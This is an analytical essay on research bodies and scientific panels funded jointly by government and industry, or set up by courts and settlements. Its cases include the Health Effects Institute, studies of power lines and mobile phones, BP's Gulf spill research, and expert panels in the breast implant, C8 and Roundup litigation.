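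In January 2026 EPA changed how it uses research like the institute's. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher 2026), a report from Harvard's school of public health, describes a new rule that ended the agency's long-standing practice of putting a dollar value on better health when it sets pollution limits. The agency would consider only the costs to industry. Mary Rice, a lung specialist at the school, said she was worried about the effect on people's health.

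Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule would lower fine particles by 1 µg/m³ for a million older people, of whom 40,000 die each year. At the rate found in the institute's Medicare study, deaths would fall by roughly 0.7%, or about 280 a year. If the government values each avoided death at $10 million, the benefit is $2.8 billion, well above the rule's cost of $500 million. The change removes that benefit from the comparison and leaves only the cost.

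The change has little direct effect on the national limit for fine particles, because the courts already forbid EPA to consider costs when setting it. It matters for the many other rules in which the agency compares a control's costs with its benefits. EPA could still report the 280 deaths without putting a dollar value on them, but officials would then have no dollar figure to compare with the $500 million.

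A month later, in a decision close to the institute's original subject, EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and with it all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The agency put the savings at more than $1.3 trillion but did not estimate the costs to health or the environment, according to *EPA Repealed the Endangerment Finding and GHG Emissions Standards for Motor Vehicles* (2026), from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme. In November, in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, three outside researchers valued the harm from the extra air pollution at about $780 billion, on top of the damage to the climate. Their figure covers the repeal of standards for power plants as well as for cars and other light vehicles, so it is not directly comparable with EPA's.

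Outsiders can thus do the calculation that EPA has given up. Courts and state governments can also use the institute's research. So can a later administration, and EPA's current grant runs until August 2030, well past the next presidential election. The institute's independence matters as much to all these users as before, because neither side can easily call its research partisan.

The EPA and industry still provide 95% of the Health Effects Institute's income, more than thirty years after the National Academy advised it to find other sponsors.

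Being trusted by both sides does not guarantee survival either. Guston and colleagues give the example of the Office of Technology Assessment, which analysed technical questions for Congress. Members of both parties sat on its governing board, and it had a reputation for neutrality. A new Republican majority closed the office in 1995, mainly to show that it was serious about cutting spending.

EPA has not gone that far with the institute. The agency made the five-year award four months before it stopped valuing health benefits, so the same administration funded the research and then declined to use it in the usual way. In November 2026 the Health Effects Institute was taking applications for a three-year research award and planning its next annual conference.

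If EPA did leave, the car makers could probably afford to keep a smaller institute going. The committees could work as they do now, and the studies might be just as good. But a finding that exhaust was less harmful than people feared would come from a body funded only by car makers, and EPA would have the same reason for doubt as in 1977.

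## How have other jointly funded research programmes fared?

Governments and companies have also shared the cost of research on power lines, mobile phones and asbestos in buildings. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP alone paid for a research programme and let outside scientists pick the studies. Opponents who share the cost have a reason to watch each other, but a programme funded by one company has to rely on its contract and its scientists for that oversight.

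| Programme | Who paid | Who chose the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in US public buildings, report in 1991 | EPA and private companies | An expert panel reviewed existing research |
| US power lines, 1994 to 1998 | Federal government and matching private money, about $41 million in all | Two federal agencies |
| UK mobile phones, 2001 to 2012 | Government and phone companies in roughly equal core shares, £13.6 million in all | An independent committee |
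| Gulf of Mexico oil spill, from 2010 | BP alone, $500 million | An independent board |

### Asbestos in public buildings

The asbestos programme was a separate non-profit body, Health Effects Institute-Asbestos Research, that grew out of the Health Effects Institute. EPA and private companies with a stake in asbestos paid for it, though it is unclear how they divided the cost. EPA was considering rules for asbestos in public buildings and needed a review of the evidence first. Courts were also hearing lawsuits claiming that asbestos in such buildings endangered the people who used them.

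The panel's report, the Health Effects Institute's *Asbestos in public and commercial buildings*, concluded in September 1991 that asbestos in good repair was unlikely to expose ordinary occupants to more fibres than they would breathe outdoors. Their added lifetime risk of cancer appeared lower than the risk from radon or second-hand smoke. These findings did not apply to caretakers, maintenance staff and renovators, whose work could disturb the material. Careless removal could also raise fibre levels for a long time, so the panel saw no good health reason to remove intact asbestos to protect ordinary occupants.

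That conclusion suited building owners, who would avoid the cost of removal, and companies facing lawsuits. It also suited EPA, which had published a guide to managing asbestos in place the year before, so neither EPA nor the companies had much reason to challenge the panel. The panel's concern about workers was less convenient for them, and that December EPA announced plans for regulations modelled on existing workplace rules.

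Corn called the panel a "blue ribbon" committee in *Airborne Concentrations of Asbestos-in-air in Buildings and Exposure of Occupants*. But in *Comments on the health effects institute‐asbestos research (HEI‐AR) report*, Sterling, Collett and colleagues (1993) objected to how the panel had assessed the risk.

Any estimate of the risk to office workers has to start from people who breathed far more asbestos. Suppose, as an invented example, that factory workers who breathed 10 fibres per millilitre of air had an extra cancer risk of 10%. An office with 0.0002 fibres per millilitre has one fifty-thousandth of that concentration, so if risk is proportional to exposure, the extra risk there is 2 in a million. That is too small to check by counting cancers, so the estimate depends on the air measurements and the assumption of proportionality.

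The measurements were open to suspicion too. *Exposure to airborne asbestos in buildings* (1992) analysed 2,892 air samples from 315 buildings, all of which were the subject of litigation. Samples taken for a lawsuit may be accurate, but the side that chose where and when to take them usually had an interest in the result.

### Power lines

In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that childhood cancer was two to three times as common in homes near wiring that probably carried high currents. Later studies gave conflicting results on whether the link was real. In the Energy Policy Act of 1992 Congress created EMF RAPID, a research programme on the magnetic fields around power lines and appliances, and required private money to match the federal contribution.

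The electricity companies had already spent nearly $80 million on their own research since the 1970s, including $10 million in 1994, according to *No link yet, but EMF studies continue*. A joint programme offered them results that the public might find easier to believe.

Congress authorised $65 million over five years, half of it federal. The government actually provided about $20.5 million, or $12 million less than its share. Because private payers only had to match what the government gave, the programme lost about $24 million in all, by the estimates in the National Research Council's *Research on Power-Frequency Fields Completed Under the Energy Policy Act of 1992* (1999). Equal shares therefore double the effect of any cut. (The Virginia Department of Health gives different totals, with about $46 million authorised and another $14.5 million from a federal health institute.)

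Companies had some influence on the research questions, since utilities and their research institute took part in the workshops that shaped the programme. Federal agencies then ran it, with the Department of Energy handling the engineering and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) handling the biology. Under *42 USC 13478*, the Energy Secretary could not approve or block the NIEHS director's research decisions.

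The most useful studies tried to repeat earlier experiments that had found biological effects, and all produced negative or unclear results. In one, researchers could not reproduce a German finding that magnetic fields promoted breast cancer in rats. Nearly all the animal studies of cancer were negative, even though some of the animals lived in fields of up to 5,000 microtesla. Most people's average exposure is 0.1 to 0.2 microtesla, at least 25,000 times less.

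A survey of 1,000 people's exposure to magnetic fields showed why studies of human populations had been so inconclusive. Few people averaged more than 0.4 microtesla, so researchers had trouble finding a heavily exposed group to compare with everyone else.

The programme also wasted a good deal of its money. The National Research Council, which carried out the outside review Congress had asked for, thought only two of 11 completed engineering projects noteworthy. Some teams measured people's exposure to magnetic fields before others had finished working out how best to do it, so they could not use the advice.

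NIEHS paid for the biology through ordinary research grants, which let scientists change their plans and did not require a full report. When the programme ended, many projects had produced neither a complete report nor a published paper, and nobody could tell whether those teams had found nothing or hadn't finished. The reviewers would have preferred contracts. The Health Effects Institute avoids this problem because its contracts require researchers to report every result.

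In 1998 NIEHS asked a working group of scientists to classify the fields using the categories of the World Health Organization's cancer agency. No member voted for "carcinogenic" or "probably carcinogenic", and the group settled on "possibly carcinogenic". The National Research Council objected that the label would give the public an impression the research did not support. It thought the fields were unlikely to do significant harm and that the programme had left knowledge essentially where it was in 1997.

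The electrical manufacturers' association said the findings "should be comforting to the public", according to EC&M's *NEMA Comments on EMF Report to Congress*. An industry group's approval of results that cleared its products is poor evidence that opponents accepted them. The dispute over the label suggests that scientists who agreed about most of the experiments still disagreed about what to tell people. The National Research Council observed that someone worried about public health might accept a possible link that someone else would reject for lack of a plausible mechanism.

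### Mobile phones in Britain

Britain's programme began with a loss of trust in the government's radiation advisers. The National Radiological Protection Board kept telling people that phone masts met the safety guidelines, but people wanted to know whether the guidelines were still good enough. *The co-production of public uncertainty* (Stilgoe, 2007) describes how the government responded in 1999 by forming a new expert group under Sir William Stewart, a former chief scientific adviser. The handling of mad cow disease had recently embarrassed the government, and Stewart later said that no scientific committee would ever again say there was no risk.

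In 2000, Stewart's group recommended a research programme under a "demonstrably independent panel", with phone companies and the public sector sharing the cost. The Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research (MTHR) programme started the next year. Government and industry first put in £7.36 million, split equally, according to the MTHR Programme's *Report 2007* (2007). Core funding eventually reached about £12 million, still in roughly equal shares. Government departments and private companies paid another £1.6 million for projects outside the core priorities.

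A committee of scientists, first chaired by Stewart, set the priorities and picked the projects. It included four members from overseas, one of them from the World Health Organization. The committee funded only 16 of the 82 proposals it received in its first round. It also held public meetings about what to study and, partly in response, paid for research on people who believed that masts and phones made them ill, and on cancer in children living near masts.

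Experiments on volunteers had to follow a common design. Each person received a phone-like signal, a plain radio wave and no signal, in random order. Secret codes controlled the equipment, so neither the volunteer nor the researcher knew which one was being used. Most of the experiments used the same modified phone, which made their results easier to compare.

At the University of Essex, a team that included Stacy Eltiti and Elaine Fox tested people who said they were sensitive to masts. The MTHR programme funded the study (Eltiti 2007). These volunteers reported headaches and nausea when the researchers told them the signal was on. In the blind tests, 2 of the 44 sensitive volunteers and 5 of about 115 others could tell every time whether it was on, which is between 4% and 5% of each group.

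The Mail & Guardian's *Research clears cellphone masts* (2007) reported that campaigners disagreed about the findings. Mast Sanity rejected the study because 12 of the original 56 sensitive volunteers had dropped out, and they might have been the most sensitive. The worry was reasonable, and Fox accepted that the smaller group made the test less powerful. But none of the 12 had correctly identified the signal in the first blind test. Powerwatch, another campaign group, called the study one of the best so far.

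Powerwatch's praise is better evidence of acceptance than the programme's own reports, because Powerwatch had hoped for a different answer. That acceptance didn't extend to every study. After a later MTHR-funded experiment cleared the masts used by the emergency services, SWNS's *TETRA radio mast sickness is all in the mind* quoted a critic who called it "sheer wickedness" to debunk the sufferers' cases. The programme also had critics on the other side. Stilgoe cites a sociologist who thought the research unwarranted because phones could not do harm, and scientists who thought official caution undermined the evidence of safety.

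By the time the final report appeared in February 2014, the programme had supported 31 projects and produced almost 60 papers. One project compared nearly 1,400 young children who had cancer with four times as many who did not, and found no link between cancer and masts near the mother's home at birth. Another compared just over 800 leukaemia patients with about 600 of their non-blood relatives, and found no link between leukaemia and phone use. The MTHR Programme's *Report 2012* (2013) cautions that it is hard to estimate anyone's exposure to masts, since the signals are weak and come from many sources.

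Phone companies had little to dislike in these results. The least welcome was probably that using a phone while driving impairs performance, even with a hands-free kit, but earlier research had already shown this. The programme therefore never had to publish a finding that would have tested its independence, whereas the Health Effects Institute did when its panel accepted the study of diesel and miners. The programme's structure makes it plausible that funders could not influence the outcome, but the only assurance of this comes from the programme itself.

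### What the phone study found later

The MTHR programme also paid to start the British part of COSMOS, an international cohort study of phone users. When the programme closed, public bodies took over the British funding. In Sweden and Finland, phone companies contributed through government agencies, and in Finland an industry association also gave money through a hospital district. The researchers say their agreements guaranteed them complete scientific independence.

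*Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk* (Feychting, Schüz and colleagues, 2024) reports on COSMOS, a study that followed 264,574 people in five countries for a median of about seven years. Earlier studies had mostly asked people with brain tumours to recall their past phone use, and illness can affect memory. The COSMOS researchers asked participants about their phone use before any tumour appeared, and checked many of the answers against phone companies' records.

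The researchers found 149 gliomas, a common type of brain tumour that is often malignant. People who had used a phone for 15 years or more had 0.97 times the risk of those who had used one for under ten. The tenth of participants with the most hours of calls had 1.07 times the risk of light users.

The result for the heaviest users rests on only 20 tumours. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 1.86, so the data are compatible with a risk up to 86% higher. The researchers also combined COSMOS with two earlier cohorts, which gave 764 gliomas among people who had used phones for at least ten years. The relative risk was 0.94, with an upper confidence limit of 1.04. This estimate is much more precise, but the earlier cohorts had no record of how many hours each person had spent on calls.

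Critics responded quickly. Microwave News' *COSMOS* (2024) pointed out that about 70% of the gliomas were glioblastomas, the most aggressive kind, compared with an expected share of about half. The study did not discuss this. The high share across all participants is worth investigating, but it does not show that phones are responsible. That would require glioblastoma to be more common among heavy users than among light ones.

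Michael Kundi, an emeritus professor in Vienna, argued that the follow-up was too short. If phones make existing tumours grow faster, cases would appear somewhat earlier, and a seven-year study could easily miss the shift. Feychting's team replied that Kundi's letter in effect endorsed its conclusions. Microwave News noted that the reply did not address Kundi's suggestion that exposure might make tumours more malignant.

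Moskowitz, Frank and colleagues (2024) wrote on behalf of a group of scientists who think current exposure limits are too lax. They said the study's flaws were too serious for it to provide reliable estimates of risk. One of the signatories was Alasdair Philips, long associated with Powerwatch, the group that had praised the Essex experiment. Germany's radiation protection office, BfS, by contrast, read the results as showing no greater risk of brain tumours from long or heavy use.

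COSMOS is still running. In Imperial College London's *UK COSMOS Newsletter 2026* (2026), the British team announced a new survey with tests of hearing and thinking, and said researchers were studying heart disease, stroke and fertility. An earlier analysis of 78,000 people found more headaches among frequent texters but not among people who spent longer on calls. Since texting exposes the head to very little radio energy, posture or habits are a likelier cause than radiation.

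### BP and the Gulf of Mexico

BP's Deepwater Horizon well began leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. On 24 May, while oil was still escaping, the company promised $500 million over ten years for research on the spill. The resulting programme became the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative. *From Disaster to Understanding*, a history of the programme, traces it to a phone call from BP's chief scientist, Ellen Williams, to Rita Colwell, a former director of the National Science Foundation. Colwell then assembled a team of scientists to direct the research.

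BP alone funded the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative. No government or opponent of BP had a funder's say in how the programme ran, so the safeguards depended on BP's contract with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a non-profit organisation based in Mississippi. That contract, the *Master Research Agreement* of March 2011, gave an independent board of research leaders all decisions on which projects to fund.

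The board could not change the general research themes without BP's approval, and BP and the Alliance jointly approved the content of each request for proposals. The Health Effects Institute's sponsors may comment on a draft request but cannot veto it, so BP had more formal power over the research agenda than any car maker has at the Institute. It is unclear whether BP ever used this power to exclude a subject it disliked.

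The first grants were awarded before the contract existed. BP (2010) lists $40 million in fast-track awards, including $10 million to the National Institutes of Health and the rest to research bodies in the Gulf states. There was good reason to move quickly, since scientists needed samples before the oil broke down or drifted away. But these awards, 8% of the total, lacked the protection that later ones had.

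The programme had one advantage over the Health Effects Institute, whose funding comes up for renewal every five years. BP committed the full sum at the start, so the board had less reason to worry about losing the next round of funding over an awkward finding.

Some of the findings were awkward for the company, which was facing claims over the spill. Scientists in the programme helped to show that part of the oil had sunk to the seabed in clumps of plankton and mucus, where nobody could skim it off or easily measure the damage. That finding is better evidence of the programme's independence than the contract is.

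According to the programme's own history, a central premise was that neither BP nor the Gulf governors would influence the choice of research or the resulting papers. This account shows what the founders intended, but not whether fishermen, environmental groups or the lawyers suing BP believed them.

A second fund of the same size, easily confused with the first, came out of the criminal cases over the spill. The federal government asked for it as part of the settlements, and the National Academies' *Who We Are* describes it as a 30-year endowment that the Academies run themselves. The companies paid for it as part of a legal penalty, whereas BP had offered the money for the first fund within weeks of the accident and had helped to write the terms.

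## Can courts and settlements create panels that both sides accept?

BP funded ten years of open-ended research on the Gulf. A court hearing an injury lawsuit considers a narrower question, such as whether a product can cause a disease at all. Lawyers call this general causation, as distinct from whether the product made a particular person ill. In most American trials, each side hires its own experts on the question, and the jury decides whom to believe.

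A judge can appoint neutral experts, as one did in the 1990s for lawsuits over silicone breast implants. The two sides can also set up a panel as part of a settlement and promise in advance to accept its answer. DuPont and its neighbours in West Virginia did this in 2005, and the maker of the weedkiller Roundup tried to in 2020.

### Why judges rarely appoint experts

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, lets a federal judge appoint an expert witness even if neither side has asked for one. The judge may invite nominations and may appoint anyone the parties agree on, according to CustomsMobile's *Rule 706. Court-Appointed Expert Witnesses*. The expert must tell both sides the findings, and both may cross-examine the expert, as FindLaw's *Assisting the Court* explains. The judge decides whether the jury may know that the court appointed the expert. The committee that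 drafted the rule worried about lawyers "shopping for experts" and "the venality of some experts", according to its notes, reprinted in *Rule 706*.

Few judges use their power to appoint experts. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging 1993), a study for the federal courts' research agency, surveyed every active federal trial judge. Of the 431 who replied, only 86 had ever appointed an expert under the rule, and 45 of those had done so just once. Yet 87% of the judges who gave an opinion thought such experts could help in some cases. Twenty years later, Sidak (2013), who had served as a court's expert himself, still called the practice "rarely employed" in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*.

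Judges usually explained that few cases need a court-appointed expert. Of the 81 judges Cecil and Willging asked, 50 considered appointing one an extraordinary step. Thirty-nine judges cited respect for the adversarial system, in which the parties, rather than the judge, produce the evidence. Some had trouble finding a suitable expert, or paying one when a party was poor. Others realised they needed help only just before the trial.

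A court's expert also has great influence. Of 58 judges who described how their cases ended, only two reported a result that contradicted the expert's advice, though many added that other evidence had pointed the same way. In one mass lawsuit over working conditions, a court-appointed doctor examined every worker, and the jury followed the doctor's finding every time, sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the employer. One court feared that such experts could turn a trial by jury into a "trial by witness". That may be an improvement when the expert is right, but the jury is unlikely to notice when the expert is wrong.

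### Choosing four scientists for the breast implant cases

In the early 1990s thousands of women sued the makers of silicone implants, saying the silicone had given them lupus and other connective tissue diseases, in many of which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. Sam Pointer, a federal judge in Alabama, managed the pretrial stage of the federal cases, which eventually numbered more than 27,000. In *Neutral Science Panels*, a study for the courts, Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) followed Pointer's experiment with a neutral panel of scientists and interviewed most of the people involved.

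One manufacturer suggested a national panel of experts in 1994, but Pointer refused because it would be expensive and the science was changing quickly. By 1996 the two sides had swapped positions. Judges in Oregon and New York had begun recruiting experts, and the women's lawyers feared that these judges would rely on those experts to throw out claims before trial. The lawyers therefore asked Pointer for a national panel, which one of them called "our last chance to keep the right to jury trials alive". The manufacturers now objected that Pointer had no power to create one, but he went ahead.

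So each side supported or opposed the idea depending on whether it seemed useful. By July 1997 the implant maker Dow Corning was praising the panel and predicting that it would find too little evidence of harm, according to Business Insurance's *JUDGE CONVENES MEDICAL PANEL TO ASSESS BREAST IMPLANT CLAIMS PART 22* (1997).

Pointer left the search for scientists to a selection panel of six people with backgrounds in law, mathematics, physics and medicine. They spoke to hundreds of scientists over six months and ruled out anyone who had done research on implants, taken a public position on them or had close ties to a party. These criteria excluded many of the people who knew the most about implants. Toxicologists were especially hard to find because so many had worked for the manufacturers.

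Candidates also had to sign a conflict-of-interest form modelled on one from the National Academy of Sciences. One candidate had said on the telephone that there was no conflict but, when asked to sign the form, revealed a five-figure payment for testifying for a manufacturer six months earlier and then declined to sign.

The selection panel chose an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. All four were professors at universities in the United States or Canada, and each had turned the job down at least once.

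### What Pointer asked and what the panel found

Pointer asked whether existing research gave a "reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants cause or worsen connective tissue diseases, unusual forms of those diseases, or immune problems. He did not ask about local injuries such as scarring. The four scientists were to review published work, not to run experiments or examine patients. The parties sent them more than 2,000 documents, enough to fill 35 feet of shelf.

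He also asked whether other qualified scientists could reasonably disagree with the panel. A scientific review might mention such disagreement in passing, but it can matter a great deal in court, where a jury may side with a respectable minority.

The panel reported in November 1998. Each of its four members wrote a chapter, and all concluded that there was no reliable basis for saying that implants caused the diseases. The epidemiologist found no association with any of the connective tissue diseases, separately or together. The immunologist thought many of the available studies were too poorly designed to show much. The rheumatologist noted that many of the women's complaints were common in people without implants.

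One of the women's lawyers complained that the panel had used the wrong standard of proof. A civil claim only has to be more likely true than not, and scientists usually want more certainty. The complaint is fair in principle, but the standard probably made little difference here, since the epidemiologist had found no association rather than a weak one. Later independent reviews of the evidence agreed with the panel.

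Pointer's original worry about changing science was still reasonable. He had not asked the panel about cancer, and its selectors had decided against including a cancer specialist. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration reported a possible link between breast implants and a rare lymphoma, which doctors later tied mainly to textured implants. This does not contradict the 1998 report, but anyone who had read the report as showing that implants were safe in general would have been wrong.

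### The challenge to one member

Early in 1999 lawyers questioned the four scientists under oath. The women's lawyers learned that one scientist had raised money from manufacturers for a medical conference that had nothing to do with implants. The scientist had told the selection panel about $5,000 from one company but not about $500 from another. The scientist had also received a $750 fee for attending a half-day meeting. A statistician who had helped the scientist was doing work paid for by a foreign subsidiary of one of the manufacturers, and nobody had checked the statistician for conflicts of interest.

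The women's lawyers asked Pointer to remove the scientist, dismiss the rest of the panel and withdraw the report. He refused, finding that the money had not affected the work. He also said he had deliberately let the panel keep up ordinary professional contacts with drug companies. The form required members to report any new conflicts to the selection panel, which had since dissolved.

But Pointer would not stop the lawyers from asking about the payments on the record. The scientist threatened to resign if they asked, but then answered all their questions. Pointer later wrote of a "cultural chasm" between scientists, who tend to judge a study by its contents, and lawyers, who want to know who paid the author.

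The small sums worry me less than the gap in the rules. A better procedure would have revealed the payments before the report came out, when Pointer could have replaced one member with little disruption. Unlike a standing institute, a panel created for one dispute has to work out such rules as it goes along.

### What the report did to the lawsuits

The panel took about three years and cost $940,000, of which the federal courts paid $734,000. The parties paid another $1.16 million for lawyers to represent the scientists, and editing the videotapes of the scientists' testimony had added $165,000 by the end of 2000. The total was about $2.3 million, or roughly $84 for each of the 27,000 cases. Hiring experts for even a few hundred separate trials would have cost far more.

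Pointer had meant the videotapes to be the main product, for use in trials around the country, but they were still unfinished in March 2001, and most of the cases had settled by then. The written report influenced the litigation instead. Pointer said that claims for disease throughout the body had dropped out of the negotiations and that settlements had shrunk as a result. Federal judges cited the written report, along with other reports, when they excluded experts who blamed implants for such diseases.

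The panel's findings were not binding. In one case a federal judge kept them from the jury, which awarded the plaintiff $10 million. The trial judge later overturned the verdict for lack of reliable scientific evidence.

The two sides did not both accept the result. Hooper and colleagues found that the manufacturers' lawyers were pleased with the process, while most of the women's lawyers thought it had failed to resolve the science properly. The panel still changed the litigation, because it persuaded judges.

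Oregon's version was quicker and cheaper. Judge Robert Jones received reports from four scientific advisers within about four months, for $76,000, and relied on the reports in excluding the women's evidence. A prominent biochemist, who was also the judge's first cousin, found the advisers. The adviser on epidemiology thought the women's epidemiologists had generally used sound methods, but Jones excluded their testimony on other grounds. The women's lawyers were disappointed, and some had complained that they had little say in choosing the advisers.

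### The bargain over C8

DuPont used the chemical C8, also called PFOA, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. C8 got into drinking water on both sides of the Ohio River, and residents sued. In February 2005 a state court approved a settlement that provided for a panel of three epidemiologists.

For each disease, the panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link" with C8, which the settlement defined as a link that was more likely than not among the residents it covered, given the available scientific evidence. The lawyers had written the civil courts' standard of proof into the scientists' instructions, which avoided the dispute over standards that arose in the implant cases.

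If the panel found a probable link between C8 and a disease, DuPont could not dispute in residents' lawsuits that C8 can cause that disease (general causation). Each resident still had to prove that C8 had caused their own illness. If the panel found no probable link, the residents gave up their right to sue DuPont over that disease. They also had to wait for the panel's answer before suing for any injury.

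Each side had reason to take the risk. The residents would otherwise have had to prove harm from a chemical that hardly anyone had studied in people. DuPont could hope to end most of the claims for good and would not have to fight any of them for several years.

Lawyers for the residents and DuPont jointly chose the panel's members: Tony Fletcher of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, David Savitz of Brown University and Kyle Steenland of Emory University. Between August 2005 and July 2006, a separate company interviewed about 69,000 people and took blood samples, according to the C8 Science Panel. Participants could earn $400, which helps explain the high turnout.

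The panel had expected to answer the question from this survey and the published research, but soon found too few studies of people and carried out its own. A survey taken at one moment is weak evidence about causes, because an illness might alter the amount of C8 in someone's blood. The researchers therefore estimated how much C8 the plant had released since the 1950s, where it had gone and how much each person had taken in each year. They also interviewed about 32,000 adults again.

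The C8 Science Panel released its results in stages, including *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer*, *Probable Link Evaluation of Diabetes* and *Probable Link Evaluation of Autoimmune Disease*, all published in 2012.

| Date of reports | Probable link | No probable link (among others) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | High blood pressure in pregnancy | Birth defects, miscarriage, premature birth, low birth weight |
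| April 2012 | Kidney cancer, testicular cancer | Other cancers considered, adult-onset diabetes |
| July 2012 | Ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease | Rheumatoid arthritis, lupus, Crohn's disease, multiple sclerosis |
| October 2012 | High cholesterol | Other high blood pressure, coronary artery disease |

Harry Deitzler, one of the residents' lawyers, said the reports left "no doubt" that C8 in the water had caused serious disease, according to the West Virginia Record's *Science panel releases final C8 exposure reports, adds new disease to list*. His claim was stronger than the panel's own wording, which was "more likely than not". The panel had also found in DuPont's favor on most of the diseases.

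### From the panel to the 2017 settlement

About 3,500 residents with the linked diseases sued, and a federal court in Ohio handled their cases together. DuPont argued that the panel had not shown that each person's dose was high enough to do harm. Judge Edmund Sargus ruled that the settlement contract bound the company, so covered residents with a linked disease did not have to prove general causation again.

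It could still be hard to determine what had made each person ill. Suppose, for illustration, that C8 raises the rate of kidney cancer by half, a relative risk of 1.5. Of every 15 cases among exposed people, 10 would have happened anyway and five would be due to C8. The chance that C8 caused any one case would then be one in three, which is less than "more likely than not". A plaintiff would need further evidence, such as unusually high exposure or the absence of other causes.

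Juries nevertheless found for the residents in the three cases that reached verdicts before the settlement. In October 2015 a woman with kidney cancer, which DuPont had blamed on obesity, won $1.6 million. Two men with testicular cancer won $5.6 million in July 2016 and $12.5 million around the turn of the year. In February 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims, an average of roughly $189,000 each.

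The panel found against DuPont on six diseases, and the promise made in 2005 kept DuPont from hiring new experts to contest the findings. The implant panel could not prevent such a challenge. Without the promise, each trial would probably have begun with a long argument over whether C8 could cause cancer at all.

### What the residents gave up

Under the settlement, the panel would find no probable link if C8 almost certainly did not cause a disease, but also if the evidence was too thin to tell. Either way the residents' claims for that disease would end, so gaps in the research worked against them.

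Such gaps are hard to avoid with rare diseases, even in a very large study. Suppose that eight of the most exposed residents would be expected to get a certain disease without C8, and that C8 raises the expected number by half, to 12. Even if C8 had no effect, chance would produce 12 or more cases about 11% of the time, so scientists would have trouble telling whether C8 was responsible. If they reported no probable link, people whom C8 had made ill would lose their claims.

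Later research suggests that this may have happened, though not only to the residents. In 2022 a National Academies committee reviewed the family of chemicals that includes C8 and found sufficient evidence of an association with reduced growth in fetuses and infants, whereas the panel had found no probable link with low birth weight. But the committee rated the evidence as only "limited or suggestive" for four of the six diseases the panel had linked to C8: testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis and high blood pressure in pregnancy. The comparison is rough, because the committee used a different standard and looked at other chemicals too. Still, DuPont could also argue that it had paid for some findings that a later review might not have made.

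The losses were not total. *C8 Science Panel Probable Link Findings*, a page from the residents' lawyers at Hill, Peterson, Carper, Bee & Deitzler, notes that residents without a linked disease could still be entitled to medical checks for one. And a resident who had refused the bargain in 2005 would have had very little evidence to take to court.

### Why a judge doubted the Roundup panel

Bayer, which in 2018 bought Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, wanted a similar bargain. Many users had sued, saying that Roundup had given them non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had called Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, a probable carcinogen, but EPA disagreed. Monsanto lost the first three trials. In June 2020, Bayer settled almost 100,000 of the lawsuits for $10.9 billion, according to Courthouse News.

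That left everyone who had used Roundup and might sue later. Under a separate agreement, a panel of scientists would decide whether Roundup could cause the disease and, if so, at what dose. Its answer would bind both sides in all future cases. The agreement needed the approval of Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, who was sceptical from the start. He raised four main doubts in *Pretrial Order No. 214* (2020).

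He questioned whether it was lawful to let scientists decide general causation, even if both sides agreed, because that decision normally belongs to judges and juries. He also did not see what the users would gain, since juries were already awarding large sums to people like them. And he doubted that many users would get a real chance to refuse. Unlike former football players, whom their league can contact by letter, a migrant farmworker who once sprayed Roundup may never hear of the settlement.

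His other objection was that the panel's conclusion could still bind people after later research had undermined it. The panel might decide in 2023 that Roundup does not cause cancer, and a reliable study might strongly undermine that conclusion in 2028. Someone who fell ill in 2030 would still have lost the case because they had not sent in a form ten years earlier.

The same objection applies to the C8 settlement, which also bound people who fell ill later. But the C8 panel spent years doing new research on the people its findings would bind, most of whom lived in a few water districts where lawyers could reach them. They also had much less to lose, because nobody had yet won a trial over C8 and disease. An agreement could let a new panel reopen the question if the evidence changed, but Bayer would presumably have paid much less for that, since it wanted finality.

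The lawyers withdrew the agreement within days and proposed a $2 billion version in February 2021. This time users could still sue, but not for punitive damages, and they would have to let the jury hear the opinion of a seven-member science panel. Chhabria (2021) asked why users should agree to this in advance when the trials were going so well for plaintiffs without a panel. Courthouse News reported that Elizabeth Cabraser, who represented the users, warned that the Supreme Court might eventually eliminate many of their claims.

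Chhabria rejected the deal that May. In *Pretrial Order No. 235* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021), he wrote that a fair panel did not seem like a great sacrifice at first. But Monsanto wanted the panel because its experts had lost in three trials, and a neutral opinion could greatly reduce the users' chances of winning.

Chhabria had to decide whether the deal was fair to the users, even if an unbiased panel would provide better evidence and might expose a weakness in their case. They were giving up an advantage for very little. The compensation fund would last about four years, while experts on both sides had testified that the disease can take 10 or 15 years to appear.

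The federal cases went on without a panel. Chhabria had already heard the rival experts in person before the first trials and let some of the plaintiffs' experts testify, as he recalled in an order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Juries then had to choose between the two sides' experts. Bayer won most of the trials that followed the 2021 order, so the users' advantage was less secure than it had looked.

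### The 2026 settlement

Cabraser's warning partly came true in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that Roundup users could not sue Bayer in state courts for failing to warn them about cancer. In November a Missouri judge approved a nationwide settlement of up to $7.25 billion over two decades (Lieb 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer*). The settlement covers people who are already ill and people who become ill later.

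The Supreme Court's ruling makes Chhabria's refusal look riskier than it did in 2021, but probably not mistaken. The earlier fund could have run out by about 2025. Users who fell ill after that would have had to sue, without punitive damages and with the panel's opinion in evidence, and would still have faced the ruling.

Lieb's account of the new settlement mentions no science panel, and it is hard to see what a panel would do. Average payments range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used Roundup, how old they were at diagnosis and how ill they are. Bayer still denies that Roundup causes cancer, and it can make these payments without anyone deciding whether Roundup does.

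## When has industry-funded research failed to stay at arm's length?

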